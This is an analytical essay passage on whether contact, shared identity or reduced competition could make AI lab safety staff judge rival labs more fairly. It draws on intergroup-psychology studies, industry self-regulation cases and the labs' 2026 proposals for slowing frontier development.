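Lowe ran one of these himself and published it in 2021 as *Types of Contact*. He recruited 1,261 young men from different castes in rural India and randomly assigned them either to month-long cricket leagues or to a control group. Some players were on single-caste teams and others were on mixed teams. He also assigned opponents at random, so some men mostly played against other castes.

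Players whose teammates had all been from other castes chose about 50% more other-caste players when they picked a team for a future match. Sharing a team also led to more friendships across caste, and it reduced favoritism by about a third when the men voted on who should receive cricket rewards. The voting result is especially relevant because the vote measured how much people favored their own side, which studies of contact rarely do. Playing against men of other castes had no such benefits. Lowe's estimates of its effects were negative but imprecise, so it may have done some harm or none.

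Lowe also paid some teams for individual performance, which gave teammates a reason to compete, and others for team performance. Sharing a team helped about equally under both schemes. This is encouraging for joint projects, since researchers from two labs who both want credit for a finding might still come to think better of each other. But the rivalry between labs is mostly between employers, which is more like playing on opposing teams. In the leagues, a player's teammates and opponents were different men, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the same person is both, as a rival lab's researcher would be on a joint project.

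In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) tried something similar with groups that had much more reason to distrust each other. The Islamic State had driven about 100,000 Christians from their homes in 2014, and many of them believed their Muslim neighbors had been complicit. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian teams in two northern cities for two-month leagues. Randomly chosen teams got three additional Muslim players, who had also fled the Islamic State, and the others got three additional Christian players.

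Christians on the mixed teams were 13 percentage points more likely than those on all-Christian teams to say they would sign up for a mixed team next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims. Mousa also found that matches between mixed and all-Christian teams were no more hostile, as measured by yellow and red cards. In an exploratory analysis, the benefits were greatest among the mixed teams that reached the final. Labs might therefore expect more goodwill from a joint evaluation that finds and fixes a serious problem than from one that ends in a dispute over what to publish.

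Mousa found no detectable change outside the league. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city forty minutes away. She also invited them to a mixed social event and let them donate their $1 survey payment to a church or to a charity that served both religions. Christians from mixed teams used the voucher, attended the event and chose the shared charity about as often as other Christian players. They were no more comfortable having Muslims as neighbors, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering just as much.

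Christians on mixed teams did shift in one broader attitude, scoring 0.43 standard deviations higher on a measure of national unity, mainly because more of them agreed that dividing Iraqis by religion and ethnicity is arbitrary. They endorsed a larger shared group without becoming more comfortable with the particular people it would include. This gives some reason to doubt that a field-wide safety identity would make staff fairer.

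### From one colleague to a whole lab

The players in Mousa's study changed how they treated Muslims they might meet on the field, but not how they felt about Muslims in general. Psychologists call this the problem of generalization, and it is the most important weakness in the case for using contact to make researchers judge rival labs more fairly.

Lowe's review suggests that the problem is common. Within the same experiments, contact had a smaller effect on attitudes and behavior toward the whole out-group than on outcomes that included the people met. The difference was 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations, but this estimate is uncertain because only a dozen or so comparisons allow the test. Clochard found that contact improved both kinds of outcomes. The two findings are compatible, since the effect on the whole group can be real but smaller. Both are harder to reconcile with Pettigrew and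 Tropp's claim that contact helps as much with the whole group, or even with groups that nobody met, as with the people met.

The usual explanation is that people treat a likeable out-group member as an exception, which is easier when he seems untypical of his group. David Wilder tested this in 1984 by having students meet a visitor supposedly from a rival college. The visitor was either pleasant or unpleasant, and either fitted the college's stereotype or did not. Students thought better of the college only after meeting a visitor who was both pleasant and typical. For this reason, the psychologists Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown argued that people should stay aware of each other's groups during contact, which goes against the advice to treat everyone as an individual.

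Joint safety work is probably a poor way to meet typical members of a rival lab, because the people who volunteer for it are likely to care a great deal about safety. A researcher who thinks the rival is reckless will blame its executives or product teams, so meeting its safety staff may only persuade her that they are good people in a bad company. The qualities that make it easy for her to befriend them, such as a shared worry about the technology, also make them look like exceptions. Contact with the rival's product managers might change her opinion of the lab more, if it went well, but they would not be assigned to a joint evaluation.

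This failure to generalize is sometimes reasonable. If an incident happened because executives cut the testing period short, the researcher learns little about it from the honesty of three engineers, and she would be right to keep her opinion of the lab. Contact would make her fairer only if she had wrongly assumed that nobody there was careful.

There is some reason to expect goodwill to spread further among labs than it did in Iraq. Mousa's players could not vote to give the prize to a teammate, so their goodwill had reached Muslims on other teams in the league. Lowe's cricketers also traded and made friends with men of other castes who had not been on their teams, though these effects were weaker and he found no sign that they reached beyond the village. The safety staff of the frontier labs may be few enough, and meet often enough, to resemble a league or a village. In that case, contact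 could well make the researcher fairer to the rival's safety team, including people she has never worked with, without much changing her opinion of the company.

Contact can also reduce goodwill. In youth programs in Lebanon and India, Mousa, Ghosh and their colleagues found that more contact sometimes made members of the dominant group less willing to seek out the other group later. Lebanese participants who had shared classes with Syrians for twelve weeks showed less prejudice in surveys, but participants from mixed classes were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. Perhaps they had already had enough contact. Among the labs, staff at the market leaders would be most likely to react this way, because they have the least to gain from the others.

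### People who link teams at work

The closest workplace evidence concerns boundary spanners, the members of a team who deal with other teams on its behalf. A researcher a lab sends to a joint evaluation would be one. *Boundary Spanners' Identification, Intergroup Contact, and Effective Intergroup Relations* (Richter, West, van Dick and Dawson, 2006) examines 53 work groups in five health care organizations. It looks at how strongly the boundary spanners identified with their own team and with the whole organization, how often they had contact with other teams, and how harmonious and productive relations between the teams were.

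Richter and colleagues found only limited support for a role of contact, although the contact hypothesis predicts that frequent contact makes a large difference by itself. The combination of a boundary spanner's two loyalties mattered more. Strong identification with the team went with better relations between teams when the person also identified strongly with the organization, and this link was strongest among those who also had frequent contact. Contact seems to have helped people who already felt that they belonged to something larger than their team. This gives some support to Gaertner and Dovidio, though these people also kept their attachment to the team.

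Richter and colleagues did not assign contact or loyalty at random, so good relations between teams may have encouraged both. Like the merged banks, the health care teams also had conditions more favorable to contact than AI labs do, because they shared an employer that could promote people for cooperating and settle their disputes.

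## The case for keeping lab identities within a larger one

Supporters of dual identity expect frontier labs to resemble the health care teams Richter studied, where loyalty to both the team and the whole organization was associated with better relations between teams. Their argument starts with the benefits people get from belonging to a group.

Groups meet many psychological and material needs, and Dovidio and colleagues acknowledge that stressing what two groups have in common can make members want to reassert the difference, particularly if they identify strongly with their own group. Suppose the researcher with the two incident reports joined her lab because she thought it took safety more seriously than the others. At a joint workshop, a speaker says that it no longer matters which company anyone works for because everyone is on the same side. Someone with little attachment to their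 employer might welcome this. But to her, it implies that her reason for choosing the lab doesn't matter, and she may respond by looking for more ways in which her lab is better.

Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg tested this idea in an experiment with science and humanities students, published in 2000. They led some students to think of themselves only as members of their university, some only as science or humanities students, and some as both. Students who thought only of the university were the most biased toward their own field, and those who thought of both identities were the least biased.

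Merging the groups had the opposite effect in the 1989 experiment, probably because the groups were so new that their members lost little when they disappeared. By contrast, people choose a field of study, spend years on it and expect others to know them by it. Lab staff resemble Hornsey and Hogg's science students in this respect, although the students had no salary or shares at stake.

Hewstone and Brown, who wanted people to stay aware of each other's groups during contact, also proposed giving each group its own role in a shared task, so that members can take pride in what their group contributes and still see that they need the other. In a joint evaluation, one lab's team might search a model for dangerous abilities while the other examined its internal workings, with neither able to write the conclusions alone. If both teams ran the same tests instead, they could easily compare who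 did better. But frontier labs hire similar people to do similar work, so to divide the roles, one lab would have to accept that the other was better at something both care about.

Some evidence points against keeping subgroup identities. In an experiment by Wit and Kerr that Dovidio and colleagues describe, six people decided how much to give to a fund that benefited them all. The experimenter presented them as one group of six, two groups of three, or six individuals. People gave the most when they saw themselves as one group and the least when the experimenter stressed the groups of three. But the experimenter never presented both levels to the same people at once, so the experiment shows that dividing people can reduce giving but doesn't test dual identity.

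### When each group sets the standard

Dual identity has its own risk, which the psychologists Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel described in 1999 and called in-group projection. People usually judge which of two groups is better by a standard taken from the larger group that contains both. If the members of each group believe that their own habits are what a proper member of the larger group does, they will find that the other group falls short of a standard that seems neutral.

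Sven Waldzus and colleagues found the pattern among teachers in Germany. Primary-school and high-school teachers disagreed about which group was more typical of teachers, and each group rated itself as more typical than the other group rated it. In an earlier experiment, Waldzus and colleagues led some Germans to think of Europe as diverse and others to think of it as unified. Those who thought of it as diverse were less inclined to see Germans as the typical Europeans and had better attitudes toward Poles. A larger identity may therefore do more good if people believe there are several ways of belonging to it.

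A field-wide safety identity could therefore make lab staff less fair. While our researcher thinks of the rival as just another company, its habits seem merely different from her own lab's, but once she thinks of its staff as fellow members of the safety field, the same habits can look like failures to meet the field's standards.

The staff of two labs could agree on all the facts and still each favor their own lab. Suppose everyone rates Lab A 8 out of 10 for the access it gives outside evaluators and 4 for what it publishes about its models, and gives Lab B the reverse scores. If each lab's staff think their own lab's strength should count for three-quarters of the overall grade, they will give their own lab a 7 and the other a 5.

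| | Outside access | Disclosure | Grade from Lab A's staff | Grade from Lab B's staff | Grade with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Lab B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

An experiment that switched the lab's name on an incident report would probably miss this kind of favoritism. Lab A's staff might grade every report the same way whichever lab had written it, because their bias lies in what they think matters. A survey would have to ask staff how much each practice should count before mentioning which lab followed it to catch this bias. Even then, the answers would be ambiguous, because someone who cares about outside access may have joined Lab A for that reason, and her weights would reflect an opinion she held before she worked there.

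### Mergers and the stronger partner

Mergers are the nearest workplace parallel, because staff have to take on a larger identity while they still remember the old one. In 2001, Deborah Terry, Craig Carey and Victor Callan published a study of employees of two merged airlines, one of which had had higher status than the other. Staff from the lower-status airline adjusted worse to the merger, but they did better if they believed that people from either side could get ahead in the new company. Among staff from the higher-status airline, the same belief tended to go with worse adjustment, apparently because they found that openness threatening.

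Daan van Knippenberg and colleagues surveyed staff at merged organizations in 2002 and found that loyalty to the old employer carried over to the new one mainly among people from the dominant partner. They attribute this to continuity. The dominant partner's staff could see the merged organization as a larger version of their old one, while the other partner's staff had lost theirs.

Continuity would also give staff at the market leaders a reason to welcome a field-wide identity, since the field's conferences, test methods and vocabulary would come largely from their own companies. Their enthusiasm would be poor evidence that they had become fairer to smaller labs. But both merger studies are surveys and don't show that dominance caused the difference. Like the bank survey, they cover people who had no choice about joining the larger group.

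### The reply, and its limits

Gaertner and Dovidio accepted much of this criticism and added dual identity to their model as a second form of recategorization. But Dovidio and colleagues report that members of majority groups tend to prefer a single common identity, while members of minorities prefer a dual one. Judging from the mergers, this may be because the common identity already resembles the majority's own, so the majority gives up little by adopting it.

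An experiment at Colgate University in the US shows how this mismatch can do harm. White students watched a videotaped interview with a Black student whom they expected to meet. He followed a script designed to make a good impression. When the interviewer asked at the end how he saw himself, he said, depending on the version, that he was primarily a Colgate student, a Black person, a Black Colgate student or a unique individual. The viewers then filled in a standard questionnaire on attitudes toward Black people, and they also received an envelope with an invitation to volunteer for a Black student organization.

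Viewers showed the least prejudice and volunteered the most time when he called himself only a Colgate student. The other three answers did not differ reliably in their effect on prejudice, but the dual identity tended to produce the most negative attitudes. Dovidio and colleagues argue that it departed from the single identity that White students preferred. A dual identity can annoy the people who hear about it, even if it makes the person who holds it more comfortable. At a joint workshop, staff from a market leader might likewise take it badly when an engineer from a smaller lab insists on speaking for his company. This extrapolates a long way from an experiment about race at a college, and the experiment doesn't show whether the engineer himself would become more or less fair.

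Michael Hogg, Daan van Knippenberg and David Rast proposed another solution in 2012, intergroup relational identity. They argued that leaders should make the relationship with the other group part of what it means to belong to one's own, rather than describe what both groups have in common. Staff at Lab A might come to say, "We are the people who test Lab B's models, and they test ours." Leaders can encourage this by how they talk about the other group, by working with it themselves and by forming a joint leadership with its leaders. The two sides need not share a single ideal, so the proposal avoids the quarrel over who is the typical member. But the argument was theoretical, and the approach depends heavily on leaders who get along.

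### Two plans for slowing down

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed rules for slowing the development of the most capable models. The year's exchange had begun with agreement in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on labs to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a great idea and promised to do the same. Reece (2026) quoted Altman's reply in *Pacing the frontier* and commented that the two men "don't agree on very much".

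OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the company's proposal on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that labs should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained to be an assistant. A lower score means better prediction. He published OpenAI's own scores, although this would show competitors where the company stood. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he also proposed common limits that no developer would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone.

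Anthropic's proposal came eight days later, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement. The table takes its details of the proposal from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, restated their company's position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

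| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve the next one | A ceiling on how far AI may surpass people, which can rise as safeguards improve |
| Yardstick | Time, plus safety standards that depend on a model's capability | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
| Enforcement | Law, with authorities able to block training or release | Safety standards shared by the labs |
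| What the lab had already done | Admitted evaluators, delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, begun to try a 14-day wait | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, published its perplexity scores |

In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) summed up the difference between the labs by saying that Anthropic is concerned with how fast AI advances and OpenAI with how much smarter than people it becomes.

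In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) explains why he thinks Anthropic's staff might find it hard to trust OpenAI's plan. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before writing the letter. He believes the difficulty begins with the staff's sincere wish to do good. They justify building ever more powerful models partly on the ground that other companies would be worse custodians, so if they came to think better of OpenAI, they would have less reason to think well of their own work. He calls OpenAI's disclosure "a true olive branch" and worries that his former colleagues will struggle to accept it as one.

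Zarkesh is describing something slightly different from in-group projection. Staff who project treat their own lab's ways as the standard for everyone, and may do so without needing the rival to be bad. The staff in his account do need the rival to be bad, because their good opinion of their own lab depends on the comparison. His account is therefore a bigger problem for supporters of dual identity, who assume that a researcher can stay attached to her lab without disadvantaging the rival. If she values her lab for being the responsible one, she can't fully accept that the others are responsible too without losing some of what she values.

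### Projection or honest disagreement

If in-group projection explains the dispute over the two plans, we would expect each lab to propose its own practices as the rule for everyone and overlook what the other has done. If the labs simply disagree about which limits would work, we would expect people unaffiliated with any lab to raise the same objections as the staff, and each lab to concede the other's valid points.

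Both labs did propose standards that resemble their own work. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it. He asks recruits who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He presents Anthropic's recent measures as first steps toward the law he wants for the industry. OpenAI likewise measured its models on text from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR.

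Each lab also gave the other little credit. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and they cite their own pause but no competitor's measures. They may not have known about the delay Anthropic announced that day, but Altman had publicly welcomed the evaluator plan in September. Zarkesh faulted Amodei for giving OpenAI's disclosure a single sentence, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese news report on the letter.

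None of this is strong evidence of projection. A company that honestly believes in a practice will both adopt and recommend it, so a lab's proposal would resemble the lab with or without projection. Suspicion of the other side's motives isn't conclusive either, since people outside the labs share it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats Anthropic's delay as a convenient gesture from a company that had listed its shares eleven days earlier, and points out that nobody outside the company could check when the training run had been due to start.

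The objections to perplexity look much more like honest disagreement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called perplexity an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and noted that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Mowshowitz (2026), an independent writer, had already raised the same point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and objected that the measure misses at least half the picture and that differences in data and method make scores hard to compare between labs. Zarkesh, who wanted Anthropic to welcome the proposal, calls the measure a very rough guide to the harm a model can do. Pachocki himself listed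 several of its weaknesses, including the different datasets that developers use.

The details of a limit also matter enough for reasonable people to argue about them. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began solving open math problems, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent rate, a lab would go from 0.76 to that range in roughly five to six months. A limit in that range would soon constrain whichever lab led on this measure. It would be too lenient on a lab that relied more on later training, because the score would understate that lab's real strength. Zarkesh himself says that OpenAI may expect a limit based on perplexity to favor it.

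Kaplan also called Pachocki's article valuable, said he was eager to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve twelve days after OpenAI had published its scores. This is roughly what Zarkesh feared his former colleagues would be unable to do. Goodwill may not have been the only motive, since Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic four days earlier to publish its scores or explain why it thought the measure was poor. But Anthropic would probably not have published its results on a rival's measure if it had seen no merit in it.

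Honest disagreement seems to explain the argument over perplexity better than in-group projection does. Projection, or plain favoritism, better fits the labs' silence about each other's sacrifices, because their plans are fairly similar. Amodei's fifth principle would let authorities stop a lab from training or releasing a model until it met safety standards matched to its capability. OpenAI's second principle would require proof of sufficient safeguards before a lab moves past each capability threshold. One might expect staff at either lab who noticed this similarity to mention it.

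The labs also share assumptions that people elsewhere reject. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and doubts that the risks can become very small without many years of slowdown. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even the "top" of Anthropic's race "woefully inadequate". If projection is occurring here, the most important standard being projected may be one that both labs share.

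Public essays by executives are a limited guide to what staff think. Zarkesh's letter gives a closer view of the staff, but it is one man's account, written after he decided to leave. He grants that Anthropic had historical reasons to distrust OpenAI, and he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman, as IT之家 reports. He changed his mind after leaving Anthropic and talking with hundreds of people, including employees of other labs. Either could have made him see OpenAI more kindly. His case supports dual identity only if the conversations changed his mind, because the proposal is for staff who still work at the lab.

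## The case that competition produces the favoritism

Zarkesh may have changed his mind about OpenAI because he no longer worked for its competitor, which is a simpler explanation than a shift in identity. Supporters of realistic conflict theory would consider this explanation first, because they hold that people favor their own group, and think badly of another, when the two groups want things that only one of them can have. If they are right, a sense of belonging to one field will do little to reduce favoritism while the conflict of interests continues.

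Staff at frontier labs have several such interests. Their lab competes with rivals for customers, so a rival's incident may bring it business. Many staff also own shares in their lab, and a lead in capability makes those shares more valuable by attracting customers, investors and researchers. The researcher who read the two incident reports therefore gains a little if people blame the rival's incident on recklessness and her own lab's on bad luck. This can affect her judgment even if she isn't aware of it.

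But labs can also lose when a rival has an accident. Suppose Lab A and Lab B have 50 customers each, and an incident at Lab B sends 10 of Lab B's customers to Lab A. If the incident also alarms a tenth of all customers into giving up AI, Lab A ends up with 54 and still gains. If a quarter give it up, Lab A ends up with 45. The two labs' interests conflict when fewer than one-sixth of customers leave, but when more than that leave, Lab A has a selfish reason to help Lab B avoid accidents. If realistic conflict theory is right, staff should be fairest to rivals when they expect the harm from an accident to spread widely.

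### The camp at Robbers Cave

Muzafer Sherif is the psychologist most closely associated with this theory, and its best-known evidence comes from a summer camp he ran in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, in 1954. Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* lists two earlier camps in the series, in Connecticut in 1949 and New York in 1953.

In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1961), Sherif, Harvey and colleagues studied boys they had chosen to be as alike as possible, so that differences in background could not explain the results. The boys were about 11, came from middle-class families in the same city, did well enough at school and had never met. They thought they were at an ordinary camp, but their counselors were observers who took notes out of sight.

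In the first phase, which lasted about a week, two groups of eleven lived in separate parts of the camp. They cooked, swam and camped out, and each group developed its own leader, rules, songs and favorite places. One group called itself the Rattlers and the other the Eagles. Two homesick Eagles went home, leaving nine in that group.

In the second phase, the staff announced a tournament with a trophy for the winning side and a medal and a four-bladed knife for each of its boys. The events included baseball, tug-of-war, tent pitching and cabin inspections. At first the winners gave three cheers for the losers. But after the Eagles lost the first tug-of-war, they burned the Rattlers' flag, and the next morning the Rattlers seized and burned the Eagles' flag. Fistfights and cabin raids followed. Sherif and colleagues report that after the tournament, about 93% of the boys' friendship choices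 were from their own group.

The staff also ran a test that comes close to measuring own-lab favoritism. Each boy picked up as many beans as he could in a set time. The staff later projected what they said was his collection and asked everyone to estimate the number of beans, but they showed 35 beans every time. The boys tended to overestimate their teammates' collections and underestimate their opponents'. They judged the same number of beans differently depending on whose name was attached, as our researcher does with the two reports.

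In the third phase, the groups had contact but no common task. Over two days, they met seven times, for between 15 minutes and about an hour, to eat, watch films or set off firecrackers on the Fourth of July. They sat apart and traded insults. Several Rattlers dropped their pencils when they noticed that the brand was "Eagle". At the last meeting, a lunch, the groups threw rolls and mashed potatoes at each other for about ten minutes.

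In the fourth phase, Sherif introduced what he called superordinate goals, which both groups wanted badly and neither could reach alone. The staff first cut off the camp's drinking water by closing a valve and stuffing a tap with sacking. Boys from both groups searched the pipeline, took turns trying to clear the tap for more than 45 minutes, and shared the water in a friendly way, but that evening they threw food at each other again. The groups later pooled money for a film neither could easily afford. On a camping trip, when the truck that was supposed to fetch their lunch would not start, the boys pulled it with the tug-of-war rope. Relations improved gradually over several such tasks, and most of the boys asked to go home on a single bus. On the way, the Rattlers spent a five-dollar prize on malted milks for all twenty boys.

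Sherif and colleagues took the measurements in the table around the end of the tournament and again on the last day of camp.

| Measure | Rattlers, after the tournament | Rattlers, at the end | Eagles, after the tournament | Eagles, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Dislikes that went to the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
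| Unfavorable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |
| Ratings of own group in the most favorable category | 86.3% | 77.3% | 79.6% | 53.7% |

Hostility fell a great deal, but the boys still preferred their own side. If they had chosen friends without regard to group, about 47% of the Rattlers' choices would have been Eagles, since nine of the other nineteen boys were Eagles, and about 58% of the Eagles' choices would have been Rattlers. The Rattlers came fairly close to their figure and the Eagles did not, though boys would be expected to make more friends among those they had lived with longer. The drop in each side's ratings of its own group was not statistically reliable.

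Nobody knows whether shared goals made the boys fairer judges, because the staff did not repeat the bean test at the end for fear of disrupting the camp. The boys liked the other group more by then, but they may still have overrated their teammates. The effect of shared goals is also hard to separate from that of contact. The staff measured the boys' attitudes only before most of the contact and at the very end, so the claim that contact failed depends on what observers saw over two days.

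The third phase does not easily fit a simple version of the theory, because the hostility continued after the tournament was over and the Eagles had won the prize knives. Competition had left grievances, such as those over the burned flags. If that applies to labs, an agreement to slow down would not make staff fairer right away, and they would probably still need to work together on something.

### Whose conflict was it?

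Critics have asked how much of the conflict came from competition and how much from the adults. According to student notes on Coggle, the psychologist Gina Perry argued in 2014 that the observers influenced the boys much more than Sherif had intended. Her example was that the Rattlers took their name after a senior counselor impressed them by shooting two snakes. Student notes are a weak source, but Sherif's own account supports the general point. Sherif and colleagues say they adjusted the scores in the events they judged so that both sides would keep hoping to win, and tipped the final event to the Eagles. They also sent the Rattlers to the ball field first on the morning after the flag burning so that the boys would find the damage.

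The psychologist Frances Cherry has drawn attention to Sherif's 1953 camp, where the boys blamed the staff for the friction and Sherif had to stop the study. A contest can therefore turn people against whoever set it up rather than against their opponents. Staff at two competing labs may likewise come to see the race as something executives and investors have imposed on them, and feel closer to each other as a result.

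These criticisms weaken the claim that competition alone produced the hostility more than they weaken the claim that a shared need can reduce it, although the staff arranged that need too. The study covered one camp of twenty boys and had no comparison group, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

### Chemical companies with a common reputation

Companies differ from boys at camp, but two industries have tried something fairly similar. In each, an accident at one company threatened the others, and the companies set up a program to raise everyone's standards.

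The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in October 1989. The industry's reputation had been falling for years, partly because of a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between one chemical company and another, so careless companies hurt the reputations of careful ones too.

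All members had to accept ten principles and six codes with more than a hundred management practices. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association held thousands of meetings a year where members could discuss problems. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

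Responsible Care gave companies contact with one another, shared norms and a shared fate, but they still competed for the same customers. Supporters hoped that member companies would adopt new values and that leading firms would shame or teach the laggards. Skeptics expected companies to join for the reputation and do little else.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested these predictions using the emissions that factories have to report to the US government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release in each year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. They measured a company's improvement as the change in its plants' average score from one year to the next.

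Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, by a statistically significant 0.045 points a year on this scale, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was still negative but no longer significant, so they are more confident that the program didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

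A second test included the years before the program began. From 1990, non-members' yearly cuts in toxic emissions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' cuts were only about 2 points larger. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the ten years, but members didn't lead the decline.

King and Lenox's models explain less than a tenth of the variation in yearly improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox also did not measure favoritism. Managers may have come to feel part of one responsible industry without changing how they ran their plants, though that feeling would have done little for people living nearby.

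*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves. A company that cuts corners keeps all the savings but bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation. King and Lenox add that a common code can work as a "smoke screen", because it makes companies look alike to outsiders and so protects the worst of them. A field-wide safety identity might protect careless labs in the same way, if outsiders began to assume that anyone who attended safety workshops was careful.

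### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

The US nuclear industry had a similar problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the operators' position well, since another accident anywhere could have ended the industry.

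The institute inspects every plant with teams that include experienced staff from other operators. It keeps each plant's grade from the public, but chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare with the others. An executive whose plant has a poor grade has to face the colleagues whose business he is endangering. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the institute's evaluations when it sets premiums, so a plant with a poor grade pays more for insurance.

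The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs all of this with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice given its own assessment to the commission, which then inspected and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

| | Responsible Care | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
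|---|---|---|
| What threatened every company | Loss of public trust after accidents such as Bhopal | Another accident like Three Mile Island |
| Who checked performance | The company itself | Teams that included staff from other operators |
| Who saw the results | The association | The operator, and other chief executives in private |
| Cost of a poor result | Gentle pressure | Embarrassment before peers, higher insurance costs, possible shutdown |
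| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, because of government regulation |
| Outcome | Members improved no faster than non-members | Lower accident risk, in Rees's judgment |

The comparison supports realistic conflict theory. Nuclear operators had less to gain from each other's failures because government regulation limited competition among them. A company that neglected safety also suffered the consequences directly, so the industry's shared fate was part of each company's own interest. Chemical companies shared a fate too, but a single company could usually ignore it.

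The comparison between the nuclear and chemical industries does not show which difference mattered most. There were also fewer nuclear operators, which made it easier to notice and shame a laggard. The evidence about chemicals is statistical, while the evidence about nuclear operators is one scholar's judgment. Supporters of the shared-identity explanation could also point out that the institute's inspectors worked inside each other's plants, which is much closer to a mixed team than anything Responsible Care required.

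In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argued that effective programs rely on pressure from outside the industry and on impartial checks, often by third parties. The chemical industry moved some way in that direction. By 2002, it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

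Frontier labs are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete hard, like chemical companies. Anthropic's plan for slowing down, which would let authorities block training or release, would move the labs closer to the nuclear arrangement. Standards that the labs agree on among themselves, or through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, would look more like early Responsible Care unless someone outside could punish a breach.

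### The reply from identity theorists

Psychologists who explain favoritism by identity answer first that it appears without any conflict of interests, as it did in Tajfel's experiments. Even at Robbers Cave, the rivalry began before the tournament. The boys who became the Eagles decided they needed a name only after learning of another group in the camp. The Rattlers resented hearing strangers on what they considered their ball field, and each group demanded a game before meeting the other. One Eagle suggested making friends with the other boys so that nobody would hold a grudge, but the next day, before the first game, he called one of them "Dirty Shirt".

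A supporter of realistic conflict theory could answer that Sherif's boys did have something to quarrel over, the ball field. They also went much further than Tajfel's boys, burning flags and raiding cabins rather than giving their own group a few extra points. Favoritism may not need conflict, but conflict seems to make it much stronger. For labs, this suggests that joint work might reduce the milder favoritism but leave the part that comes from competition.

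The second answer is that shared goals work by making people feel like one group, so that the boys who pulled the truck together thought of themselves, for a while, simply as campers. Some of Sherif's observations fit this. On the bus home the boys sat without regard to their groups, and near Oklahoma City they crowded together at the front to sing "Oklahoma", a song about the state they all came from.

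Other details fit a merger less well. The boys agreed that each group should pay $3.50 for the film, although that meant 39 cents from each Eagle and only 31 from each Rattler. Boys who saw themselves as one group would presumably have split the bill equally among all the boys. They accepted an arrangement that was fair between two groups, which Sherif thought was an important step because each side had begun to trust the other to do its share. Shared goals seem to have produced something closer to dual identity than to a merger, though nobody asked the boys how many groups they felt there were.

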